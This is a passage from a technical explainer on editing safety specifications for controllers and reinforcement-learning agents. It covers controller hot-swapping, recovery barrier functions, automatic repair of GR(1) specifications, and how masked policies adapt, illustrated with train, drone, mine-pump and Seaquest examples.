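3. Otherwise, keep the filter in use and track the robot's position on the old map.

Corsi and colleagues prove that if all obstacles stand still, including those the robot has not seen yet, every permitted action leads to a safe state. In that state, the algorithm again permits at least one action, whatever the robot's new view contains. If the switch succeeds, the test in step 2 ensures that the new filter has a safe action. If the switch fails, the old filter still has one because it never blocks every action.

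The proof assumes stationary obstacles because the old map has to stay accurate. A new view can then reveal obstacles outside the old square, but the free ground inside it stays free. The proof no longer holds if a pedestrian steps onto that ground or a dispatcher withdraws permission to use it. If the train's line moves from 250 to 150 metres, the old filter still lets the train run to 250 metres, so delay is safe only if the dispatcher keeps the whole stretch clear until the switch.

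The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the switch ever happens. Unless the example train can reverse, it never enters the invariant set for a line at 150 metres, so the old filter stays in force forever.

Railways have an explicit procedure for a new limit that may not be able to take effect at once. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train may run only as far as its movement authority extends. In cooperative shortening, the trackside equipment requests a nearer stopping point, and the train can reject the request. This function is part of the ETCS specification, and *Annex 3 ERTMS ETCS Error CRs solutions* (2022), a list of corrections from the European Union Agency for Railways, addresses inconsistent terms in the function's description. RCA (2019), a draft architecture for railway control, includes one scenario in which a request to shorten a "movement permission" succeeds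 and another in which it fails.

The example train would accept a proposed e if x + v²/2B ≤ e. At 0 metres and 20 m/s, it would accept a line at 210 metres and refuse one at 150. After a refusal, its old authority to 250 metres still applies, and it may accelerate. A dispatcher who wants as much track back as possible would therefore do better to propose 210 metres than 150.

Leaving the decision to the train also avoids errors from outdated reports. Suppose the train reports its position and speed, then coasts for two seconds while the dispatcher decides to move the line to 230 metres. According to the report, the train can stop at 200 metres, but by the time the order arrives, its stopping point is at 240, past the new line.

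### Planning the transition

A system that merely waits may never reach a state from which it can switch, whereas a planned transition steers it to one. Zudaire and colleagues build on a method from *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers*, which describes the change from an old controller to a new one by four events:

- *hotSwap*: the new controller replaces the old one. The plan has to work whenever this happens, because nobody knows in advance when the computation will finish.
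- *stopOld*: the old specification ceases to apply.
- *startNew*: the new specification begins to apply.
- *reconfig*: the system changes its equipment or its model of the world, for example by loading software for a new gripper.

The new controller chooses when the last three events happen. It must keep the system in G until *stopOld* and in G′ from *startNew*, and after *hotSwap* it must eventually bring about the other three events. The user also writes a transition requirement, Θ, that the events must satisfy. The standard choice of Θ forbids *stopOld* before *startNew*, so that at least one of the two specifications applies at every moment.

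If the example train can reverse, it can meet the standard requirement. The controller stops the train at 200 metres, reverses it 50 metres and declares the new line in force about 35 seconds after the order. Until then the old line applies, so the dispatcher has to keep the track clear up to that line.

Sometimes no plan satisfies the standard requirement. In one of Zudaire and colleagues' examples, a drone patrols the left column of a grid with two columns and three rows, and the right column is a no-fly zone. The new mission swaps the two columns. The permitted regions share no cell, so the drone cannot go directly from obeying the old specification to obeying the new one. The aircraft in the earlier example could switch in the column that both specifications permitted.

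The user then has to allow a gap in which neither specification applies. Without a transition requirement, the controller could do anything then, such as fly the drone through every cell of both zones. Zudaire and colleagues require the drone to stay in the two bottom cells from *stopOld* until *startNew*, which leaves it only one place to cross. A plan exists under this requirement, and they tested the mission change in flight on a Parrot quadcopter.

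In effect, Θ is a third specification, for the transition. The method can prove that a plan obeys Θ, but not that Θ is acceptable. In the example, people and other vehicles can work in the right column under the old no-fly zone, so the user has to make sure that the column's bottom cell is empty before the drone crosses.

A change of map can also restrict when the system may switch. In another example, the new mission divides the drone's surroundings into different cells, only some of which correspond to cells on the old map. The drone must be in one of these shared areas when *reconfig* happens, or the new controller would have no valid starting position. One old cell corresponds to two new ones, so the plan has to work for both.

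The original method covers only rules of the form "never leave G", not goals. Zudaire and colleagues extend it to missions with goals, such as visiting two places repeatedly. Their extension drops the old mission's unfinished goals unless Θ preserves them. An operator can therefore abandon a delivery that the new mission makes pointless, but an important delivery is also dropped if the operator forgets to protect it in Θ.

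The computation runs on a laptop on the ground while the drone continues its old mission, following only the old rules. The tests included missions with 48 to 1,834 locations. The drone's software contains a preset fallback controller, which takes over if an event occurs that the current controller does not allow for.

### What the new controller has to remember

The new controller may take over at any moment, so the method also computes a map f. For each memory state the old controller may be in, f gives the memory state in which the new one starts.

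Zudaire and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that delivers packages between places A, B and C. While it is flying, an edit adds a fourth place and changes the destinations. The same f applies whether the new controller takes over before or after the drone reaches C. If it takes over before, packages 1 and 3 are still on board, and the new mission no longer allows the drone to drop them at C. If it takes over after, the drone has already dropped them and is carrying package 2.

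Suppose the new mission also forbids carrying all three packages at once, and the new controller takes over before the drone reaches C. The controller then postpones the change of specification until the drone has dropped packages 1 and 3 at C and picked up package 2, as the old mission requires.

Without such a map, a new controller can let an agent exceed a usage quota. Suppose a drone may transmit at most ten times an hour and has transmitted seven times in the current hour when an edit lowers the limit to eight. A new controller that starts counting at zero would permit eight more transmissions, for a total of 15. If f carries the count over, the new controller permits only one more.

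If the drone has already transmitted nine times this hour, no controller can satisfy the new limit for that hour. The count is part of the state, and a count of nine puts the state outside Inv(G′) whatever the drone's position and speed. The new controller has to apply the old limit until the count returns to zero at the end of the hour.

The map f can pass on only what the old controller stored. If the old specification had no quota, the old controller would not have counted transmissions, so f has no count to carry over. The operator then needs a separate log of past transmissions or has to apply the new quota only to transmissions made after the edit.

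An edit can also be pointless because of what the system has already done. *Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* lets a user edit a robot's task while the robot is carrying it out. The user states the task in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measured quantities, often with time limits. For example, a rule might require the robot to be within one unit of a given point no later than seven seconds after an alarm. The user can change a condition or a time limit, add a requirement, or add an alternative way to satisfy the task.

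Suppose the task is to visit a room once, and the user chooses a different room after the visit. The robot has already satisfied this part of the task, so it would never go to the new room. The system detects that the condition can no longer affect what the robot does, notifies the user and recommends adding the visit as a new task.

In the demonstration, a wheeled robot with an arm carried objects to a depot. Changing a time limit took 0.005 seconds, and changing the object to fetch took 0.009 seconds. Adding a rule to avoid two cones took 0.23 seconds. Adding a second depot as an alternative took about 3.75 seconds because the system had to translate a whole new task into an automaton, a diagram of the stages the task can pass through. The robot may have to pause for edits this large. The method does not guarantee that the robot will complete its task if the environment hinders it.

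### Accepting a violation and steering back

Some new rules have to apply immediately even if they will be violated at first, and the filter then has to keep the violation as small as possible. Europe's Rail's *T62 Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by Signaller action* (2026) describes how a signaller stops a train by shortening its movement authority when there is imminent danger that the signalling system cannot detect and handle by itself. If a tree has fallen across the track at 150 metres, refusing the order is no use, because the train would still be free to run to 250 metres.

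An ordinary filter is not designed for this, because outside Inv(G′) it may have no action to permit. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, construct a filter that also works in some states outside its safe set. They start from a convex invariant set Ω with the origin in its interior, and define γ(x) as the factor by which Ω has to be scaled so that x lies exactly on its boundary. The barrier function is

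h(x) = 1 − γ(x).

If Ω is the interval from −2 to 2, for example, then x = 3 has γ = 1.5 and h = −0.5. In its simplest form, the filter permits an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − s) · h(present state),

where s is a number above 0 and at most 1 that the designer chooses. Inside Ω, this works like an ordinary control barrier function. Outside, h is negative, and the condition forces the system back towards Ω. With s = 0.3, a value of −0.5 must rise to at least −0.35 in the next step and −0.245 in the one after that. After 13 steps, less than 1% of the original excess remains. The system may approach Ω in this way without ever quite entering it.

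The condition is useful only if some action satisfies it. Wabersich and colleagues prove that one exists for linear systems with convex constraints if the system starts in a larger set Ω̃, of which Ω is a scaled-down copy. Ω̃ must be invariant even under an imaginary disturbance that pushes the state in any direction at every step, which means that from each state in Ω̃, some action keeps the next state in Ω̃ despite the push. The real system receives no such push, so the same action brings it well inside Ω̃, and into Ω if the scaling matches the size of the push. The system could therefore return to Ω in a single step, which is more than the gradual progress the filter requires.

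They tested this in a simulation of five linked inverted pendulums with ten state variables. Ω was Ω̃ scaled by 0.9, the pendulums started outside Ω, and the proposed controls were random. The system consistently converged to the safe set, and each decision took 3.4 milliseconds on average. The paper also reports an experiment with a real electric motor, but that experiment did not test recovery because the motor stayed inside Ω throughout.

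The theorem covers recovery only from the buffer zone between Ω and Ω̃. Ω̃ lies entirely within the system's constraints, so a system that starts in this zone has not yet broken a constraint. The theorem applies to an edit if the old filter kept the system in Ω̃ and the new specification requires it to stay in Ω. The system then breaks the new rule for a while but never the old one. This covers a modest, uniform tightening, but not an edit that is too large for the available controls or that moves the allowed region elsewhere.

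For the train with its line at 150 metres, the margin h = e − x − v²/2 is −50 metres. A recovery condition would require this margin to improve at every step, but full braking only keeps it constant and every other action makes it worse. No action therefore satisfies the condition, even if the train can reverse after it has stopped. The filter can at best brake fully at once, which limits the overrun to 50 metres.

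A designer also has to decide what counts as a small violation, because a set of allowed states does not rank the states outside it. If the danger is a tree at 150 metres, the speed at that point matters most, and full braking reduces it to 10 m/s. If a second train is standing at 190 metres, the length of the overrun matters more. With several controls, these aims can conflict. For example, the controller of a car that can no longer stay in its lane may have to choose between leaving it briefly at high speed and leaving it for longer at low speed.

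### Weakening the specification

If no acceptable plan leads to the new specification, the remaining option is to change the specification until the system can satisfy it. Georgescu and colleagues automate this with GR(1) specifications, short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. These have the form

(θₑ ∧ □ρₑ ∧ □◇Jₑ) → (θₛ ∧ □ρₛ ∧ □◇Jₛ).

The left side contains assumptions about the environment and the right side contains the system's guarantees. On each side, θ is a condition on the initial state, ρ is a rule that must always hold (□), and each J is a condition that must hold infinitely often (□◇). A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that fulfils the guarantees whenever the environment fulfils the assumptions. Checking realizability takes polynomial time for GR(1), compared with doubly exponential time for temporal logic in general.

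Because the formula is an implication, it is true whatever the system does if the environment breaks an assumption, and a shield based on it then no longer ensures anything. In the mine-pump example, the environment breaks an assumption when high water and methane occur together and the two rules for the pump conflict.

A monitor checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, the agent pauses and a repair program takes over:

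1. It weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. For the mine, it deletes the assumption that methane and high water never coincide.
2. It checks whether the original guarantees are still realizable. If so, it computes a new shield.
3. If not, it computes a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation.
4. It weakens the guarantees so that this counter-strategy no longer succeeds, and repeats the check until the specification is realizable.

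In the mine, the program changes "run the pump when the water is high" to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane". The rule that forbids running the pump when there is methane stays the same.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repair is sound in four respects: the new assumptions permit the observed events, the new specification is realizable, every behaviour that satisfied the old assumptions satisfies the new ones, and the same holds for the guarantees. A sound repair's guarantees may still be inadequate, since a rule that permits everything would meet all four conditions. However, the program tries stricter repairs first and reaches such a rule only if they all fail.

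They also conclude that the current state is always in the new winning region, so the agent can continue without blocking. The four properties alone do not seem to imply this. Suppose a train moving at 20 m/s must stop before a line 210 metres ahead. The specification assumes braking of 1 m/s², but measurements show only 0.8, so the repair program lowers the assumed value to 0.8. A train that starts from a standstill can still stop before the line, so the specification is realizable without any change to the guarantee. All four properties hold, yet the moving train needs 250 metres to stop and overruns the line by 40. The conclusion is correct only if the program checks realizability from the current state. The description of the repair does include this requirement, since it calls for a specification that is realizable given the events so far.

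### Two tests of automatic repair

Georgescu and colleagues tested the mine pump in a simulation where pumping costs money, the price of electricity varies and high water incurs a penalty. They trained agents for 200,000 steps while the assumption held, then tested them in a mine where methane and high water could coincide. The table's results for the learning agents are averages over ten training runs. The original shield lets any action through when its rules conflict.

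| Controller | Return in the test | Compliance with the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy for the original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed strategy for the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Deep Q-learning without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Deep Q-learning with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Deep Q-learning with automatic repair | −765 | 100% |

Automatic repair achieved full compliance with only slightly less reward than the original shield and far more than the fixed strategy for the same rules. Two learning methods that limit violations without a shield satisfied the original rules during training but complied in only about 1% of the tests.

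The table measures compliance with the repaired rules. These no longer include the original rule about high water, so a mine that floods during a methane leak counts as a success. The result shows that the shield enforces the repaired rules, but it does not show that weakening the rules was harmless.

The researchers also considered a stronger rule, that high water must always eventually recede. No controller can guarantee this if methane may stay forever, because the pump would then never run. They therefore added the assumption that methane is absent for two steps in a row again and again, which is long enough for the pump to clear high water. No finite record can prove this assumption false, since the methane might still clear later, so the monitor can only warn when methane has lasted unusually long.

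The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The shield was built on the assumption that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen, but consumption doubled once the supply fell to 48 of 64 units. The repair program allowed for the higher rate and kept the rule that oxygen must never run out. In the published example, it also deleted two of the goals for rescuing divers.

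Over five training runs of ten million steps each, the agents with automatic repair never ran out of oxygen in the test and earned 59 points on average. Agents trained with a shield that already allowed for the faster rate earned 76, but the results varied too much to establish that the two differ. Agents with the original shield always ran out of oxygen and earned nothing. Agents trained with the two methods that use no shield kept enough oxygen but earned only 20 and 22 points.

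In the Seaquest test, the submarine still had enough oxygen to surface when the safety rule changed. Under the paper's rules, it rises four units of depth per step from a maximum depth of 92, so it can surface within 23 steps. That takes at most 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate, and the submarine has 48 when the change occurs. The repair program had to give up rescues, but the test did not show what it would do if the submarine could no longer reach the surface.

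### Authority, attack and the pause

Automatic repair raises the question of who may weaken a safety rule. In the mine example, logic alone does not determine which of the conflicting rules to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the rule about water because they judge pumping while methane is present to be highly dangerous. A program that looks only for a small change to the formulas, without considering harm, could have made the opposite choice.

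The program records which assumption failed and which guarantees it changed so that people can review the decision, but the new shield takes effect without their approval. *Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* leaves the decision to a person. When the robot could not reach an object within the required 30 seconds, the system warned the user in advance, and the user extended the limit to 45 seconds. This makes the user responsible for the change, but it works only if the warning comes early enough for them to respond. As a compromise, designers could mark in advance which rules the program may weaken by itself, such as rescue goals, and which need approval, such as the ban on pumping in methane.

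An adversary could also provoke a weakening. If an attacker made the methane sensor give a false alarm during high water, the alarm would trigger the repair, and the new rules would keep the pump off for as long as the alarm continued. The mine would flood even though the shield enforced every rule correctly. The loop only weakens rules. In Seaquest, it has no step that would restore the deleted rescue goals if oxygen consumption returned to normal. A series of brief disturbances could therefore remove one guarantee after another. Georgescu and colleagues leave adversarial settings to future work.

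Pausing during a repair carries its own risk. The search for a repair can become slow when the specification is large or repairs are frequent. A simulator can wait for the result, but water in a real mine keeps rising. At the simulation's highest rate of inflow, the water would rise from the high-water mark to the maximum in four steps. A submarine at the greatest depth with 48 units of oxygen has two to spare, so a one-step pause would use up its reserve.

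A physical system therefore has to execute some default action while it is paused, and the designers have to choose one that stays safe for as long as the repair may take. The train can brake. The mine pump can switch off, which prevents an explosion but not a flood. An aircraft that cannot hover needs a holding pattern, and has to reach it before the edit or the failed assumption makes the aircraft unsafe.

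## What the trained policy does under a changed filter

Once a correct filter for G′ is running and the state is in Inv(G′), the system is safe under any policy. But the policy may perform badly because it learned what earns reward under the old filter. Suppose the train learned its policy with the line at 210 metres, and the scheduler then moves the line to 250. The new filter lets the train continue to the platform at 240 metres, but the policy has never earned a reward there and may keep stopping at 210.

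### Actions the policy has never tried

Suppose the track divides into four branches and the old specification closed the fourth throughout training. The network's logits for the open branches are 6, 2 and 1. The mask blocked all updates to the fourth logit, which is still at its initial value of 0. If an edit opens the fourth branch, its probability is

e⁰ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 1 / 414.5 ≈ 0.24%.

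The agent needs about 415 visits to the junction, on average, to try the new branch once. If it always takes the action with the highest logit, it never tries the new branch.

An untrained logit can also be too high. The network computes all its logits from shared layers, so training in one state changes the logits in others. In the first masking example, acceleration had the highest logit in a state where the mask forbade it. If the mask were changed to permit acceleration there, the agent would accelerate 67% of the time, even though it had never learned the result of accelerating in that state.

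Data collected under the old filter cannot show whether an action that filter always blocked is good. The usual way to evaluate a new policy with an old policy's data is importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded return by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. For example, if the old policy went left 90% of the time and right 10%, and the new one goes each way half the time, returns from going left are multiplied by 0.56 and returns from going right by 5. If the old filter had always blocked going right, there would be no returns from going right to multiply.

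Tightening the filter leaves only actions that the agent could already try before the change. If the change blocks the first branch, the mask splits the probability between the second and third branches, 73% to 27%. But the old policy took those branches on only 1.8% and 0.7% of its visits, so their ranking is based on little data.

### An outdated critic

An edit can also make an action worse in a state where the mask doesn't change. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that moves between two states. In the first, it can stay or go to the second, and either choice earns 0.5. In the second, both actions lead back to the first, but "Up" earns 1 and "Down" earns 0. If Up is always available, the best policy alternates between the states and earns 0.75 per step on average.

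Suppose an edit forbids Up. The old policy still goes to the second state, where it must now take Down, and its average reward falls to 0.25. Staying in the first state would earn 0.5. The mask can't correct this, because both actions in the first state are still permitted. With γ = 0.9, the old critic values the first state at 7.37, but the policy now earns a return of 2.63 from there.

If the agent uses Q-learning, it can correct the mistake without new experience. The old estimates are 7.37 for going, 7.13 for staying and 6.63 for Down. Under the new mask, the recomputed target for going is 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.63 = 6.47, so the agent now prefers to stay. In a longer chain of decisions, the correction may move back only one decision per pass through the data. Old recordings are therefore enough when the filter tightens, if they cover the remaining actions well, but the agent has to explore when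 the filter loosens.

With a projection filter, the damage depends on where the designer put the filter. In Markgraf and colleagues' environment-side version, the projection is part of the transition and reward functions, so editing the filter changes the decision process. With the train at 0 metres and 20 m/s and the line at 210 metres, a proposal of +0.5 leads to braking at −0.49. If the line moves to 250 metres, the same proposal makes the train accelerate, but the critic still assigns it the value of braking. Because of action aliasing, training also did little to favour +0.5 over +0.9, so how hard the train accelerates after the edit depends partly on chance.

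A policy-side critic estimates the value of executed actions, so its recorded transitions remain correct when the filter changes. Braking at −0.49 has the same immediate effect under either filter. The critic's estimates can still be wrong, because they depend on later actions, which now pass through a different filter. The critic also has no data on actions that were never executed under the old filter.

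A designer who puts the filter in the environment can get part of the same advantage by recording the executed action along with each proposed one. If the new filter permits the executed action, it would pass that action through unchanged when proposed, so the recorded transition is also correct for the new process. For A2C, the choice of arrangement makes no difference here either, because an edit to the filter affects state values equally in both arrangements.

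### Training without a mask

A network trained with a mask doesn't have to learn where each action is allowed. This is why Huang and Ontañón's agents got less reward when the mask was removed. Training without a mask would avoid this dependence, but Zabounidis and colleagues show that it can suppress actions that are rarely valid.

Their theorem assumes that the logit of action a in state s is φ(s)·w_a, where φ(s) is a list of features shared by all actions and w_a contains the weights for a. Suppose that a is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in a state s* that the agent has not yet reached. In the visited states, a must be worse than the best valid action by some margin. The features of s* must also overlap with those of the visited states, with more weight on states where training pushes a down harder. Each training step then lowers the logit of a in s* as well, by an amount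 κ. If K is the sum of these reductions and all n actions start with equal probability, then

π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n.

The bound holds because the changes to the n logits in any state add up to zero. If all logits start at zero, their exponentials initially sum to n, and because the exponential function is convex, these changes cannot bring the sum below n. The exponential for a is e^(−K), so the probability of a is at most e^(−K)/n. With 43 actions and K = 5, the probability is at most 0.00016.

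Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, but the theorem shows only that it is exponential in K. κ shrinks as the action becomes rarer, because it depends on how often the policy still chooses a in visited states. If all states had the same features, the probability would eventually fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

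Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness, which keeps an action's probability above exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward, β is the weight of the bonus, and γ is the discount factor. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this lower limit is e^(−10,000), which is too small to offer any practical protection.

The experiments do show strong suppression. In the survival game Craftax, the agent can descend to the next floor only at certain places. Without a mask, its probability of descending at those places fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. So if engineers had kept the train out of the closed branch with penalties instead of a mask, the policy's probability of taking the branch could be far below 0.24% when it opens.

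### Learning to predict the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues' remedy is to train with a mask and also teach the network to predict it. For each action, they add a small output that uses the shared features to estimate the probability that the action is valid. They train these outputs against the true mask. Errors count more if they would change the policy more, so the network learns most about actions it is likely to choose. When no true mask is available, the agent masks every action with an estimated probability of 50% or less.

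The table shows average returns in Craftax for the largest network tested, over four training runs. The "standard" predictor gives more weight to difficult cases but does not account for their effect on the policy.

| Training | Tested with the true mask | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and standard predictor | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and policy-weighted predictor | 48.8 | 43.2 |

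The agent's return falls by about 11%, from 48.8 to 43.2, when it uses its own predictions instead of the true mask. The paper reports a loss of 2% because it compares 43.2 with 43.9, the return of a different agent that was trained without a mask.

After an edit to the filter, the predictor still predicts the old mask. It can be retrained on the new filter's outputs, without rewards. Its accuracy is about 99%, which is too low for it to replace the filter as a safety mask.

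### Agents that rely on their filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, ten per setting, to find out whether agents come to depend on a filter. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target. They tested each final policy 100 times, with and without the filter.

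The table shows the success rates of PPO agents whose filter simulated a backup controller and switched to it when the proposed action would have made recovery impossible.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
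| 3D docking | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, PPO agents more often than SAC agents. Penalizing interventions makes this less likely. Filters that intervened only at the last moment, using an invariant set defined in advance, caused the fewest problems. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that these filters leave the agent more freedom to explore than projection does. Agents trained without a filter but with penalties for violations did best when tested without a filter, though this training allows crashes.

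*Learning When to Act* (2026) found a benefit from the filter. Its agent chooses both a control signal and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits save communication. Removing both the filter and its penalty cut the average wait from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on a cart balancing a pole, and also shortened it on a pendulum and a quadrotor. The experiment did not remove them separately, so it does not show how much each contributed.

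Removing a filter is a harsher test than changing it, because a new filter would still prevent violations. The docking results still show that a policy can succeed by relying on one particular filter for part of the task. Intervention penalties reduce this reliance, but they also teach the policy to stay away from the old boundary. A train-control policy trained with such a penalty and a line at 210 metres may keep braking early after the line moves to 250 metres.

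### Policies for changing sets of actions

Boutilier and colleagues study agents whose available actions vary at random, such as a web service that can show only advertisements with budget remaining. The set of available actions is redrawn each time the agent reaches a state, with probabilities that depend only on that state. The researchers prove that some optimal policy uses a fixed ranking of the actions in each state and takes the highest-ranked one available. A ranking suffices because an action's value does not depend on which other actions were available when the agent took it.

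A ranking of actions covers every possible mask, so there is no need to store a separate policy for each. Q-learning with a masked target learns this ranking if the data include the actions available at each step. The convergence proof is for tables of values, but Boutilier and colleagues also report using the method with neural networks in advertising and recommendation.

The ranking depends on how often each action is available. In the two-state example, if Up is available with probability p, going to the second state is better than staying when p is above 0.5. An agent trained with p = 0.9 therefore learns to go. If an edit then forbids Up permanently, the agent's ranking is still correct in the second state but wrong in the first. The theory covers actions that are available with fixed probabilities, and an edit changes those probabilities.

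Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available*, show that this form of Q-learning can diverge when states share parameters. In their example, every reward is zero and γ is 1. The estimated value of going right is θ in the left state and 2θ in the right state. If the agent moves right and finds that only "right" is available there, the update is

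θ ← θ + η(2θ − θ) = (1 + η)θ,

where η is the learning rate. Starting from −5 with η = 0.1, repeated updates on this transition give −5.5, −6.05 and so on without limit, although the correct value is zero. Without the restriction, the estimate in their example converges to −4, which is also wrong. They derive a policy-gradient method that converges to a point where the gradient is zero, under standard conditions on smoothness and learning rates. It doesn't need to know how likely each action is to be available, but it also assumes that these probabilities stay fixed.

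In a companion paper, *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) study agents that receive new actions between episodes and never lose old ones, as when a filter is loosened repeatedly. They see "very little hope" of using past experience if the new actions are arbitrary, so they assume that each action has a position in some hidden space and that nearby actions have similar effects. A newly permitted acceleration of +0.6 fits this assumption if the agent has already tried +0.48, but a newly opened branch may not resemble any of the others.

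Their theorem compares the best policy for the available actions with the best policy for all actions that may ever appear. The difference in return is at most

γρε R_max / (1 − γ)²,

where ρ limits how quickly effects change with distance and ε measures the gaps between available actions. Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900 ρε R_max, but no two policies can differ by more than 200 R_max anyway. The theorem therefore says something new only if ρε is below about 0.02, which means that neighbouring actions must have almost the same effects.

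One method divides the policy into a part that chooses a point in a learned space of actions and a second part that converts that point into an available action. When new actions arrive, only the second part has to change its structure. That second part learns by predicting which action caused a recorded transition, so it needs no rewards, but the agent still has to try the new actions.

### Preparing a policy for edits

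One remedy is to vary the specification during training, for example by drawing a new position of the line for each episode. This assumes that future edits resemble the training examples. If the policy isn't told which specification applies, it learns a compromise. For example, the two-state agent might train with Up forbidden in half the episodes. If it has no memory and isn't told which kind of episode it is in, both staying and going earn 0.5 per step on average. An agent that is told can earn 0.625 by alternating when Up is permitted and staying when it is not.

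A constraint-conditioned policy gets this information by taking the specification as an input, as in π(a|s, e) for a train with its line at e. The critic needs the same input. The current mask would not be enough, because the mask in the first state is the same whether or not Up is permitted in the second state. Like the parameterised filters, such a policy covers only the kinds of edit its designers foresaw.

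If the specification changes only between training episodes, the policy also learns to treat it as permanent. Changing it during episodes could teach the train to approach more slowly, so that it can still stop if the line moves closer. The changes in training then have to be about as frequent and severe as the real ones.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that predicts how the agent's circumstances will change and generates constraints from the prediction, so the agent can avoid a region before it becomes unsafe. This suits changes with visible causes, such as a road that becomes slippery as rain begins, but is less suited to changes that may come without warning, such as a dispatcher's decision.

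The third remedy, retraining behind the new filter, requires no assumption about what the edit changes. The filter keeps exploration safe, so the agent can try new actions deliberately. For example, raising the fourth branch's logit from 0 to 3.1 makes the agent try that branch about once in 20 visits instead of once in 415.

Retraining works only if edits are rare enough for the agent to learn between them. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, training on the pendulum took 60,000 steps. A train making one decision per second would need almost 17 hours for that many steps. A simulator can shorten this, and a conditioned policy can provide a better starting point, but neither helps much if the safety specification changes every few minutes in ways the training did not include.

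### Bounds on the lost reward

Regret is how much less reward an agent earns over T steps than the best policy in some chosen class. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average loss per step approaches zero. Several results establish such bounds for related problems.

*Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (Saha, Gaillard and Valko, 2020) studies repeated choices among K actions that are not always available. Over T rounds, the regret bound is of order √T if the actions become available independently of one another, and √(2^K T) in general. With ten actions, the additional factor of √(2^K) is 32. The problem has no states, so an action never affects which choices come later.

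Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, do include a state. They prove a bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a linear system with one state variable and unknown dynamics that must stay in a safe region with high probability. The region does not change. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) bounds both regret and constraint violations when the agent has to estimate the safety thresholds from random samples, but here too the agent receives no new requirement.

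*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) achieves zero violations in online learning with changing constraints. Its regret bound contains terms that grow with the amount of change. The constraints must also change slowly, so the guarantee does not cover moving a train's line by 60 metres in one step.

A simple bound for sudden edits follows if the agent starts learning afresh after each one. Suppose an algorithm has regret of at most c√T for any fixed specification, from any state in the invariant set. If m edits divide the run into m + 1 periods and the state is in the new invariant set each time, the total regret is at most

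c√((m + 1)T).

The total is largest when the periods are equally long. Over a million steps, the bound is 1,000c without edits, about 3,200c with nine edits and 100,000c with an edit every 100 steps. If edits continue at a constant rate, the bound on the average loss per step no longer approaches zero.

Starting afresh discards what the agent learned that still holds, so a better algorithm could lose less. The bound also compares the agent only with the best policy for each specification while it is in force. By this measure, a train that slows down because the line may soon move loses reward, even if it could not comply with the next edit without slowing down.
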